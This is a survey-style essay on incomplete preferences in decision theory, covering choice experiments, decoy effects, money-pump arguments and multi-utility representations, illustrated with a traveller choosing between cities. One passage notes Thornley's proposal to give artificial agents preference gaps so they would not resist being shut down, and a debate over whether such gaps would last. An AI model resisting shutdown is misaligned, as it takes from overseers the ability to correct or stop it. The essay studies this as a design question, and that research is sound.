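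Nielsen and Rigotti also checked whether people were unsure about their tastes or about the odds. Among participants who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% still said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of the others. When new participants received the exact odds, the figure was 37%, almost the same as before. So not knowing the odds explains little of it. (In the experiment with shapes, by contrast, not knowing the facts explains everything.)

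However, the answer "I don't know how I rank these" is ambiguous, because it is true both of someone who has no ranking and of someone who has one but can't find it. People also used it when information was missing. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid one payment in each of two gambles, 36% of a new group said "I don't know", and about half did when the payments were complicated sums. "Cannot compare", the answer that Deparis and colleagues offered in the apartment study, comes closer to describing a gap in someone's ranking.

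Earlier experiments, as surveyed by Nielsen and Rigotti, gave very different figures. In work by Cohen and colleagues from the 1980s, the experimenter made the choice for anyone who said "I do not know", and about 10% of people showed indecision. In a 2015 study by Cubitt and colleagues, people worked through lists of gradually rising payments, and 87% said at least once that they were unsure of their preference. These percentages depend too much on the method for any of them to count as the share of people who have gaps in their preferences.

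### Rome without breakfast

In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the psychologist Dan Ariely imagines a couple who cannot decide between Rome and Paris for their honeymoon. Both trips include free breakfast. The travel agent then adds a third trip, to Rome without the breakfast. No one would choose it over the first Rome trip, but Ariely expects that adding it makes people more likely to choose Rome with breakfast over Paris.

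The third trip is a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than only one of the other two. A decoy makes the option it resembles more popular, which is called the decoy effect. Huber, Payne and Puto reported the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). The effect violates regularity, the principle that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more popular. Under regularity, if 50 out of 100 couples choose Rome when the agent offers only Rome and Paris, no more than 50 should choose it when he adds the inferior trip.

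Anyone who chooses according to a complete ranking obeys regularity, because adding an option ranked below Rome cannot move Rome above Paris. Someone who draws a ranking at random each time also obeys it on average, provided that the menu does not affect the draw, because every ranking that puts Rome first among three trips also puts it above Paris. The decoy effect would therefore be evidence against both a stable ranking and the simplest accounts of noise.

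Several attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found it when they described products by numbers, but saw little sign of it when people looked at pictures or tasted the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts and obtained a reliable effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that we should not expect the effect when people already strongly prefer one of the main options, or when they do not notice that the decoy is worse. The failures are therefore better evidence that the effect is limited than that it does not exist. A free breakfast is easy to notice, but real couples imagine Rome and Paris in some detail, and many will strongly prefer one. Ariely's example illustrates the effect, but it is a poor basis for predicting what they would book.

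Incomparability allows the effect but does not quite predict it. If the traveller has no preference between Rome with breakfast and Paris, she can choose either without acting against a preference, so adding a decoy can change her choice. But if she never takes the inferior trip and tosses a coin between the other two, the decoy won't change how often she chooses Rome. To predict that she moves to Rome, one has to add a rule for choosing when she has no preference. For instance, she might take the trip that beats the most others on offer, which would be Rome because it beats the decoy and Paris beats nothing. Walasek and Brown's preferred models use a similar count.

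The decoy could also have this effect if people were exactly indifferent between Rome and Paris. An experimenter could test for this by adding a €20 voucher to the Paris trip, which would break a tie. If the decoy still led many people to choose Rome, they were not indifferent.

The simplest theory of how people with gaps in their preferences postpone choices does not fit the evidence on decoys. In that theory, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues applied to the headsets, a person waits unless she prefers one option to every other on the menu. Since the inferior Rome trip does not help her rank Rome against Paris, she should wait just as often when it is on the menu. But Tversky and Shafir found that people put off a choice less often when the menu included an inferior option. People seem to treat Rome's advantage over the inferior trip as a reason to choose Rome.

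### How much of the inconsistency comes from gaps?

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete preferences. There are at least three explanations besides incomparable options. The person may have a ranking but sometimes misread a question or press the wrong button. Her tastes may have changed. Or her trade-offs may be unstable, so that she always has a full ranking but gives more weight to sights on Monday and to food on Thursday.

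Simple error could explain the reversals in Nielsen and Rigotti's data. When participants had stated a definite preference and later had to choose between the same two gambles, they chose against that preference 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps people are unaware of. On that reading, 98% of their participants have gaps. But if each answer had a fixed chance of about 7.6% of being a mistake, two answers would disagree 14% of the time, and almost everyone would reverse at least once in 50 questions. That error rate is plausible. When one gamble paid more whatever the word was, people failed to rank it higher 11% of the time, and a gap can hardly explain that.

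Uniform error cannot fully explain the reversals. People reversed most often on the questions that other people answered with "I don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8 for both of the fixed gambles. Something made those questions hard, perhaps a tendency to produce gaps in people's preferences. But people also make more mistakes on hard questions, and someone with unstable trade-offs would change her mind most often when each option has large advantages over the other. If she had a full ranking each time, she would also sincerely report a preference, as the participants who reversed had done. Their answers therefore fit unstable trade-offs at least as well as hidden gaps.

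Changing tastes are unlikely to explain much inconsistency within a half-hour session, but people may work out what they want as they choose. Among the students who had to choose a headset from every menu, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignored the first five menus, the difference between the two groups shrank from 14 percentage points to 8. Some of these students may have started with gaps in their preferences and filled them, while others may have discovered preferences they already had.

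*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment where people could choose several options from one menu, so they could express a tie instead of picking one at random. Models with stable preferences, some of which allow ties or incomparable options, explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. The other 40% or so chose inconsistently in ways that incomparable options in a stable ranking do not explain.

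Nielsen and Rigotti provide the most direct estimate of how much ties and incomparability contribute to cycles. When people had to choose, 4.0% of their choices violated transitivity, and 29% of these violations involved a pair that the same person had called a tie or had been unable to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that such pairs can explain about a third of the violations. That estimate is too high, because 22% of the transitive comparisons also involved such a pair. If comparisons with such a pair had violated transitivity only as often as the others did, there would have been about 9% fewer violations.

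When people could also answer "exactly the same" or "I don't know", only 1.7% of their definite preferences violated transitivity, 57% less than when they had to choose. But these answers also removed hard questions on which people would have made more mistakes anyway. When Nielsen and Rigotti also counted violations involving reported ties, the rate was 3.3%, only about 18% lower than when people had to choose.

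So in these data, gaps and ties together account for between a tenth and a little over half of the intransitive choices, and the lower part of that range seems more likely. The share due to gaps alone must be smaller, but Nielsen and Rigotti do not separate the two. These figures come from small gambles with two possible payments, which people can usually rank. Participants said "I don't know" more often when the gambles were less alike or more complicated, so gaps may account for more of the inconsistency in choices between cities or careers.

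## Exchanging a trip twice and ending worse off

Suppose the traveller has a booking for Cairo with the €20 voucher (Cairo+). On Monday the agent offers to exchange it for a trip to Beijing. She has no preference between the two, and she agrees. On Thursday he offers to exchange Beijing for Cairo without the voucher. She has no preference between those two either, so she agrees again. She is now going to Cairo again, but she has lost the voucher and got nothing for it.

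Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Each trade is acceptable to her, but together they leave her worse off than when she started. If she can lose the voucher this way even though she knew about both offers in advance, perhaps it is irrational for her to have any gaps in her preferences.

### A loss she may suffer and a loss she must

The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an example from 1955. A new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, and after three exchanges he is back at his original contract and has lost $60.

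The professor could have protected himself by thinking ahead. If he had known what the three offers would be, he would have stopped after the first exchange, which gave him a contract he preferred to his original one. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that thinking ahead doesn't help. Suppose a traveller prefers Cairo to Beijing, Beijing to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cairo, and has a booking for Cairo. The agent announces three offers, of which she may accept only one:

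1. She pays €5, keeps Cairo and gets no further offers.
2. She exchanges Cairo for Beijing.
3. She exchanges Cairo for Amsterdam.

If she refused the first two offers, she would accept the third, because she prefers Amsterdam to Cairo. So when the agent offers her Beijing, she is choosing between Beijing and Amsterdam, and she takes Beijing. At the start, she is therefore choosing between Beijing and paying €5 for Cairo. She pays if she prefers Cairo to Beijing by more than €5. She could have kept Cairo for free by refusing all three offers.

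Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the person to go along with it at every step. Exchanging Cairo+ for Beijing and then Beijing for plain Cairo is non-forcing, because the traveller with gaps may refuse either exchange. If she refuses one, she won't end up with anything worse than Cairo+. If she decides each exchange by tossing a coin, she has a 25% chance of losing the voucher. An agent who hoped to exploit her might only give her Beijing for Cairo+.

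### Turning her caution against her

Gustafsson thinks that gaps are irrational all the same. He first argues that a rational traveller with a gap would not exchange Cairo+ for Beijing if she knew that the offer of plain Cairo was coming:

1. Making both exchanges is irrational, because she knowingly ends up with less than she could have kept.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
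3. Exchanging Beijing for plain Cairo is not irrational. By then Cairo+ is gone, and she prefers neither of the trips that are left.
4. So if she makes both exchanges, her irrational choice is giving up Cairo+.
5. Whether a choice is rational may depend on what she expects to do later, but not on what she will in fact do.
6. So giving up Cairo+ is irrational whether or not she goes on to take plain Cairo.

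A cautious rule is therefore never to give up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something you do not prefer to that worse version. A traveller who follows it keeps Cairo+ and loses nothing.

But the agent can exploit her caution. Suppose she has a booking for Cairo with a €40 voucher, and a difference of €40 is never enough to settle her choice between Cairo and Beijing. The agent announces four offers, of which she may accept only one:

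| Offer | What she gets if she accepts | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cairo with €20 | Accept |
| 2 | Cairo without a voucher | Accept or refuse |
| 3 | Beijing with €20 | Accept |
| 4 | Beijing without a voucher | Accept or refuse |

The argument works backwards from the last offer, where she chooses between plain Beijing and Cairo with €40 and could rationally take either. If she refuses Beijing with €20 at the third offer, she may therefore end up with plain Beijing, so caution requires her to accept. That makes the second offer a choice between plain Cairo and Beijing with €20, and again she could rationally take either. If she refuses Cairo with €20 at the first offer, she may end up with plain Cairo, and she does not prefer the other possible outcome, Beijing with €20, to plain Cairo. So caution requires her to accept the first offer. She ends up with €20 less than if she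 had refused all four offers, and this time rationality seems to require it. Gustafsson adds that a longer series of such offers could ruin her.

The argument also needs four other premises. First, the gap between the two trips must remain if either trip becomes slightly worse. Gustafsson takes this to be true of at least one trip by definition, and argues that a rational person's perplexity would extend to both. Second, the traveller must predict her later choices by reasoning backwards from the last offer, as above. Third, such a series of offers must be possible. Fourth, preferences must count as irrational if they would force an otherwise rational person into such a loss in some possible situation, even if nobody ever makes her the offers.

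Step 6 is hard to accept. Suppose the traveller is certain she will keep Beijing once she has it, perhaps because she never changes a booking twice. She has no preference between Cairo+ and Beijing, and she knows she will end up with whichever she picks on Monday. According to step 6, it is still irrational for her to pick Beijing. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling, but replies that none of his premises is about what she expects to do. That is true, but it could equally be a reason to doubt one of the premises.

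### Refusing anything worse than what she gave up

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes that people with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. A traveller who follows this rule may exchange Cairo+ for Beijing on Monday, but she will refuse plain Cairo on Thursday because she considers it worse than the Cairo+ she gave up.

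Thornley proves that the rule cannot force her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose she gave up Cairo+ and now has to choose between plain Cairo, which the rule excludes, and a third trip that she likes less than plain Cairo. By transitivity, she also likes the third trip less than Cairo+. She would therefore have seen on Monday that giving up Cairo+ would leave her with a trip she likes less, and she would have kept it.

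The rule also protects her from the series of four offers. If she has refused Beijing with €20, she may not take plain Beijing, so she will keep Cairo with €40. If she has refused Cairo with €20, she may not take plain Cairo. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to Cairo with €40 or Beijing with €20. The first is better than Cairo with €20 and the second is not worse, so she no longer has a reason to accept the first offer out of caution.

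Without a rule like this, gaps could be expensive. Suppose the agent makes 100 offers, each for the other city with €20 less than she has now, and she decides each time by tossing a coin. She will accept about 50 offers and lose about €1,000. With the rule she accepts at most one, because once she has exchanged Cairo for Beijing, every Cairo trip she is offered later is worse than the one she gave up.

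Gustafsson would object that the rule conflicts with step 3. On Thursday the traveller can no longer have Cairo+, so having given it up is a sunk cost. A friend who had never had a voucher but faced the same choice between Beijing and plain Cairo could rationally take either, and it is unclear why the traveller's past should matter. However, people who commit the sunk cost fallacy usually accept a worse future because of what they have already spent. The traveller does not, since she doesn't think plain Cairo is better than Beijing.

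### Making a plan and keeping to it

She could also plan before Monday how to respond to all the offers, and then follow the plan. Gustafsson considers several accounts of how she might keep to it and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. If she follows the plan although she now prefers something else, she acts irrationally. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she concedes that the original ones were at fault. If adopting the plan makes her unable to abandon it, she has an extra option that the agent never offered her. And if she begins to care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, he thinks she cares about something that gives her no reason to act.

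These are good objections when her preferences are cyclic. The traveller who prefers Amsterdam to Cairo would have to turn Amsterdam down to keep Cairo without paying. The traveller with gaps in her preferences has a much easier task, because she can adopt a policy of keeping to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. If she plans to take Beijing and keep it, she can keep to that plan on Thursday because she doesn't prefer plain Cairo.

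Gustafsson calls this the conservative approach and credits it to Rabinowicz. Gustafsson replies that if she does not prefer keeping to the plan either, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational. Suppose she planned to keep Cairo with €40 and has now reached the last of the four offers, plain Beijing. When she made the plan, she had a reason not to aim for plain Beijing, because she could get Beijing with €20 instead. She no longer has that reason, since that offer has gone.

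This reply may well be right, but it does not show that she will lose anything, because she can keep to her plan whether or not it would be irrational to abandon it. He needs the reply to show instead that she made her mistake earlier, which follows from steps 1 and 2 if abandoning the plan is not irrational.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) combines planning and memory in a single rule. The traveller sets aside any plan that is worse than another that is still open to her or was open earlier, and picks freely from the rest. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never carries out a plan that she considers worse than another she could have followed. The proof also covers many cases where the results depend partly on chance.

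The rule extends one by Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which means that a chain of "at least as good as" judgements never leads from an option back to itself if any of the judgements is a strict preference. This excludes a cycle among the three cities but allows some pairs of options to go unranked.

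### Three attractive principles

Yan (2022), in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, rejects step 1 instead. On this view the traveller may make both exchanges and lose the voucher without being any less rational than someone who keeps it. The argument starts from three principles that seem plausible separately:

- **Money pumps:** where no risk is involved, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will turn out worse than another available series than to make one without this defect.
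- **Series:** one series of choices is more rational than another only if some of the choices in it are more rational.
- **Available options:** when only the value of the options matters, one choice is more rational than another only if some difference between the options now available favours it.

Two cases show that they conflict. "Beijing+" is Beijing with a €20 voucher.

| | First choice | She takes | Second choice | To avoid a loss, she must |
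|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Cairo+ or Beijing | Beijing | Beijing or Cairo | keep Beijing |
| Case 2 | Cairo or Beijing+ | Cairo | Cairo or Beijing | keep Cairo |

In case 1, the principle about money pumps makes it more rational to take Beijing and keep it than to take Beijing and exchange it for plain Cairo. Both series begin with the same choice, so the principle about series implies that keeping Beijing is more rational than taking plain Cairo. In case 2, the same reasoning makes keeping Cairo more rational than taking plain Beijing. But in both cases her final choice is between plain Cairo and plain Beijing. The principle about available options would then require some difference between these trips to favour Beijing over Cairo and also Cairo over Beijing, which is impossible.

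Yan considers giving up each principle. Suppose a series of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational. For a traveller who has given up Cairo+ for Beijing, choosing plain Cairo is then rational as a single choice but completes an irrational series. If neither assessment takes priority, there is no overall answer about whether choosing Cairo is rational. If the assessment of the single choice always takes priority, assessing the series makes no difference to what she should do. If the assessment of the series sometimes takes priority, what she can rationally choose depends on options she no longer has, which violates the principle about available options.

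Yan thinks that giving up that last principle means endorsing the sunk cost fallacy, and borrows an example from David Ramsay Steele. Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she would not bother to finish an identical half-canal made by nature, the money she has spent is no reason to finish this one. If finishing it and abandoning it were equally good, she could use her past spending to break the tie, but she would not have to. Similarly, Yan thinks the traveller may follow a rule like Thornley's, but that rationality does not require it.

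To explain the appeal of the remaining principle, about money pumps, Yan compares the traveller to two people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. On the standard view, both still act rationally when they betray each other. Two parents with the same gaps in their preferences could face a similar problem choosing a trip for their child. The first picks either Cairo+ or Beijing. The second then either keeps that trip or exchanges it for a slightly worse version of the other one. If the first picks Beijing and the second exchanges it, the child gets plain Cairo, although together they could have chosen Cairo+. But neither parent could have done better alone. If the second had kept the trip, the child would have gone to Beijing. If the first had picked Cairo+, the second would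 have exchanged it for a slightly worse trip to Beijing. The parents prefer neither of these to plain Cairo. Yan thinks that one person who makes both choices is in the same position.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is imperfect because a prisoner gains something by betraying the other, whereas neither parent gains anything from losing the voucher. The parents could also have saved it with a short conversation, so most people would call them careless. The traveller could avoid her loss more easily, since she only has to remember what happened on Monday. But Yan assumes that she cannot bind herself to a plan, and even if she were careless, that would not show that her preferences were irrational.

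Gustafsson must claim that it is irrational for the traveler to lose a voucher she could have kept, but not irrational for her to ignore on Thursday that she could have kept it. These claims are difficult to hold together, and if either is dropped, the gaps in her preferences are not what went wrong. If the loss is a serious failing, it is natural to blame her for ignoring what she gave up. If she may ignore it, the loss looks more like bad luck or carelessness.

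### Would she do better to fill in the gaps?

Even if gaps in preferences are rational, people might have a reason to get rid of them, as Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?*. Thornley had suggested giving artificial agents such gaps so that they would not resist being shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell doubted that the gaps would last.

Their example is a pizza that John and David share. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy most and John likes it least. They exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But if each gives up his veto, they can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni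 first, then anchovy, then mushroom.

This agreement could be unfair if one kind of exchange came up more often than the other, so they give up their vetoes only with certain probabilities. The same method works for the traveller. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she enters a draw with a 25% chance of winning plain Cairo and a 75% chance of winning Beijing. The agent then offers to exchange Cairo for Beijing, or Beijing for Cairo+, depending on which she wins. She can keep whatever she wins, or commit to taking Beijing whenever she wins Cairo and taking Cairo+ one time in three when she wins Beijing.

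| | Plain Cairo | Beijing | Cairo+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps what she wins | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| She follows the commitment | 0% | 75% | 25% |

The commitment replaces every chance of plain Cairo with an equal chance of Cairo+. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a person with such gaps in her preferences has an incentive to commit to more preferences, until a utility function describes her choices.

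Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument assumes the traveller keeps what she has unless she prefers the new option. He proposes the Caprice Rule, which represents her as having several utility functions, such as one for each way of weighing sights against food. Under this rule, she should not make a series of exchanges if another available series leads to something at least as good on all of these functions and better on at least one. She may choose freely among the remaining series.

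Suppose she has plain Cairo and knows she can exchange it for Beijing, and then Beijing for Cairo+. The rule excludes staying with plain Cairo, so she takes Beijing. She may then keep Beijing or exchange it for Cairo+. Either way, she avoids ending up with plain Cairo when she could have had Cairo+, and she still has no preference between Beijing and Cairo+.

Thornley thinks this leaves his opponents with a dilemma. If the traveller knows which offers are coming, she can avoid the loss without filling in the gaps in her preferences. If she does not know, she will not notice that she missed Cairo+, so missing it gives her no reason to change her preferences.

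Wentworth answered that people can look ahead without knowing exactly which offers they will get. Thornley replied that the traveller can then treat Beijing as a lottery. Suppose that once she has Beijing, she has a 50% chance of being offered Cairo+ and would accept it 60% of the time. Taking Beijing then gives her a 30% chance of Cairo+ and a 70% chance of keeping Beijing. She may have no preference between this lottery and plain Cairo, in which case she can rationally choose either.

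Each side is partly right about the draw. Keeping whatever she wins is worse, by her own standards, than following the commitment. But Thornley's rule also excludes keeping everything if she applies it to whole plans. To avoid the loss, she needs a plan for responding to the offers, which she can make without coming to believe that Beijing is a better holiday than Cairo.

Wentworth also pointed out that in Thornley's examples the agent never prefers keeping its gaps to filling them in. Thornley conceded that this indifference is still a problem. It matters to someone who wants to design a system whose gaps will last, but it gives the traveller no reason to fill in hers.

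### Does remembering amount to having a ranking?

Another reader of *Why Not Subagents?* objected that Thornley's rule still fills the gaps in the traveller's preferences, only more slowly. Each time she chooses without a preference, she in effect acquires one, because she must act consistently with that choice from then on. Thornley answered that her preferences would become complete only after she had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

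A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised a similar objection to Petersen's rule, that the agent would pick a plan at the outset and then act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose, using the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off for the water.

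Yan's two cases show how far the objection holds. In case 1, a traveller who remembers past offers takes Beijing over Cairo+ and keeps it when the agent offers plain Cairo, as if she ranked Beijing first, Cairo+ second and Cairo third. In case 2, she acts as if she ranked Cairo first, Beijing+ second and Beijing third. No single ranking explains both holidays, because it would have to put Beijing both above and below Cairo. But someone who watched her book only one holiday could easily think she had a full ranking, because one of these rankings would explain what she did.

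This assumes that she considers only past offers for the same holiday, which is reasonable because a voucher she turned down last year was not an option for this year's holiday. If she remembered every offer, giving up Cairo+ once would permanently rule out plain Cairo, and giving up Beijing+ would do the same for plain Beijing. If an agent then unexpectedly offered her only those two, the rule would forbid both. Even if she remembered every offer, she would not have a full ranking, because the rule would never settle her choice between the best available trips to each city.

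When she encounters options she had never thought of, her past choices may settle some of the new comparisons. Petersen proves that this effect is limited, and that for some sets of options she will never come to act on a full ranking, however many choices she faces.

She uses her memory of turning down a voucher for Beijing only to decide between two trips when she prefers neither. She does not think that having turned it down makes Cairo a better holiday, although one could make her choices fit a ranking by treating "Cairo after turning down Beijing+" and "Cairo after turning down nothing" as different options.

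## Six rankings of three cities: representing preferences that have gaps

Most economic models need a single ranking of the traveller's options, and she doesn't have one. A modeller can make one by filling in the gaps. The result, called a completion, is a full ranking that keeps every preference and indifference she has and adds the ones she lacks. A completion is strict if it has no ties between options she found incomparable.

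*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) cites Szpilrajn's theorem, which guarantees that transitive preferences with gaps have at least one completion. Cyclic preferences have none, because any ranking must drop a preference in the cycle.

### Twelve completions and no way to choose

If the three cities are incomparable for her, there are 3! = 6 strict completions. Adding Cairo with the €20 voucher (Cairo+) gives 4! = 24 strict orders. She prefers Cairo+ to Cairo, which rules out half of them and leaves 12 completions. Each contains that preference and five that she does not have, and her preferences give no reason to choose one completion over another. If ties are allowed, there are 13 completions without the voucher option and 31 with it.

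One could combine the 12 rankings by majority vote. Cairo+ is above Beijing in eight of them, and Beijing is above plain Cairo in eight, so the majority order is Cairo+, Beijing, Cairo. But the traveller has no preference between Beijing and either version of Cairo, and the order would be the same if the voucher were worth one cent. Adding Cairo+ to the list also raises the share of rankings with a Cairo trip first, from two out of six to six out of 12. The result depends on how many versions of each trip are listed, not on what the traveller thinks of Beijing.

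The number of completions also grows quickly with the number of options. Ten incomparable options have 3,628,800 strict completions. If a person has preferences among some of the options, counting the completions can be hard. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, cite a proof that this counting problem belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

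### Two utility functions that have to agree

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory of expected utility for people with gaps in their preferences. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of the standard theory. His theory still assigns each option a number, and a preferred option always gets a higher one, but an option can also get a higher number without being preferred. For example, a function could assign 3.1 to Cairo+, 3 to Cairo, 2 to Beijing and 1 to Amsterdam. The traveller prefers Cairo+ to Cairo but does not prefer Cairo to Beijing, and someone who sees only the numbers cannot tell these cases apart.

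A second function can show which differences are preferences:

| | Cairo+ | Cairo | Beijing | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second function | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In a multi-utility representation, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every utility function in the set gives it at least as high a number. The person therefore prefers the first option if no function gives it a lower number and at least one gives it a higher number. She is indifferent if every function gives the two options equal numbers. The options are incomparable if one function gives the first a higher number and another gives the second a higher number.

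Four options make six pairs, and the two functions give these results:

| Pair | First function favours | Second function favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo+ and Cairo | Cairo+ | Cairo+ | She prefers Cairo+ |
| Cairo+ and Beijing | Cairo+ | Beijing | Incomparable |
| Cairo+ and Amsterdam | Cairo+ | Amsterdam | Incomparable |
| Cairo and Beijing | Cairo | Beijing | Incomparable |
| Cairo and Amsterdam | Cairo | Amsterdam | Incomparable |
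| Beijing and Amsterdam | Beijing | Amsterdam | Incomparable |

These are the traveller's preferences. The voucher adds 0.1 to Cairo in both functions, so she wants it, but 0.1 is not enough to raise Cairo+ above Beijing in the second function. Any bonus smaller than 1 would have the same effect.

*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) traces the idea of using several functions to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who mentioned it without working it out. In a correction published under the same title as his original paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. A linear function values a lottery at the average value of its prizes. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) then proved more generally that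 if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, a set of utility functions represents them. The theorem has a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list of cities meets.

Dubra and colleagues also proved that the set is unique in a certain sense, and Leonetti gives the details for a similar theorem. Rescaling the functions, adding a constant to any of them, or including their averages doesn't change the preferences they represent. Averages make no difference because, if both functions give Cairo+ a higher value than Cairo, so does every average of the two.

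This uniqueness depends on preferences over lotteries. If the traveller only compares the trips themselves, quite different functions represent her preferences equally well. Swapping the numbers for Beijing and Amsterdam in both functions would leave the results in the table of pairs unchanged. Using 12 functions, one for each strict completion, would also work. The two functions are therefore not evidence of two competing motives, one favouring Cairo and one favouring Amsterdam. She might have reached the same preferences by comparing the cities on three criteria or by trying a range of weights, as with the graduate's two careers.

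### What averaging does to Beijing

Someone who wants a single ranking after all might average the two functions. Let w be the weight on the first function, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on the second. The averages are:

- Cairo+: 3.1w + 1.1(1 − w) = 1.1 + 2w
- Cairo: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w
- Beijing: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- Amsterdam: 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

Beijing's average is 2 at every weight, so it can come first, even in a tie, only if neither Cairo+ nor Amsterdam exceeds 2. That requires w to be at most 0.45 for Cairo+ and at least 0.5 for Amsterdam, and no weight meets both conditions. Amsterdam comes first if w is below 0.475, Cairo+ comes first if w is above 0.475, and they tie at 2.05 if w is 0.475. If the agent withdraws the voucher, the three cities tie at w = 0.5, but Beijing still never comes first alone.

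Yet the traveller doesn't prefer anything to Beijing, so she can choose it without going against any preference. A modeller who tried every possible weight would conclude that she could never have a reason to choose Beijing over both alternatives.

This conclusion comes from the numbers the modeller happened to pick. If both functions gave Beijing 2.9 instead of 2, they would still put the options in the same order and so represent the same preferences among them, but Beijing would come first at every weight between 0.05 and 0.9. The sizes of the differences between the numbers would mean something only if the traveller also had preferences over lotteries on the cities.

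Averaging still preserves her preference for Cairo+ over Cairo, since Cairo+ stays 0.1 above Cairo at every weight. Nishimura and Ok point out that adding up all the functions in a set always gives a completion, but adding up only some of them may not. For instance, a function that measured only sights would give Cairo+ and Cairo the same number, so a modeller who used it alone would lose her preference for the voucher.

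Artificial agents with several objectives are commonly designed to combine them in a weighted average. Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that such agents cannot recognise incomparable options. If an agent adds up its objectives with fixed weights, either one option scores higher or the two tie. If it lists every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another, it cannot tell whether two options on the list are incomparable or tied, or whether people clearly prefer one. Wang thinks this makes it harder to align an agent with values that have no exact rate at which they trade off, and gives people a reason not to trust it with important decisions. An agent that learns from people's choices also cannot tell whether someone preferred Lisbon to Barcelona or picked it without a preference. As a possible remedy, Wang suggests giving the agent several reward functions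 with slightly different weights and letting it form a preference only where they all agree. This is a multi-utility representation, so the difficulty comes from combining the objectives into one number, not from using numbers. Wang has not tested the remedy, and argues that an agent that recognised a hard choice would still be unable to resolve it as people sometimes do, by reconsidering what it wants. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build an agent that can change its objectives in this way.

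### Separating confident preferences from choices

A multi-utility representation describes what the traveller prefers, but it does not predict where she will go. Nishimura and Ok therefore describe a person by two relations. The first contains only the comparisons she is confident about, and it is transitive but may have gaps. The second records what she chooses from each pair of options. It has no gaps, because she always chooses something, but it may contain cycles. If she sometimes chooses Cairo over Beijing and sometimes Beijing over Cairo, the second relation counts them as tied, but the first can leave them incomparable.

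Nishimura and Ok call the pair of relations a preference structure if it meets two conditions. First, her choices must be consistent with her confident comparisons, so she never chooses Cairo over Cairo+. Second, if she chooses A over B and is confident that B is at least as good as C, she must at least sometimes choose A over C. The same holds if she is confident that A is at least as good as B and chooses B over C.

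These conditions allow her to choose Cairo over Beijing, Beijing over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cairo every time, because she is not confident about any of these comparisons. They also allow the choices she made with the voucher, if she was tossing coins. They do not allow her to always choose Cairo over Beijing and always choose Beijing over Cairo+. She is confident that Cairo+ is better than Cairo, so if she always chooses Beijing over Cairo+, the second condition requires her to choose Beijing over Cairo at least sometimes.

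That condition may be too strict for someone with gaps in her preferences. If she always accepts the agent's default, she may make the choices the condition excludes without acting against any preference. Nishimura and Ok could reply that someone who chooses Cairo over Beijing tentatively thinks Cairo is better, and should think the same of Cairo+. That is reasonable if she has such an opinion, but the traveller who accepts the default doesn't have one.

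The theory also covers choices from more than two options. The traveller first sets aside any option she is confident is worse than another on the menu. From the rest, she may choose any member of the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If the agent offers her all four trips, she sets aside plain Cairo. She may take any of the other three if her choices between pairs of them form a cycle, but she takes Beijing if she always chooses it over both Cairo+ and Amsterdam.

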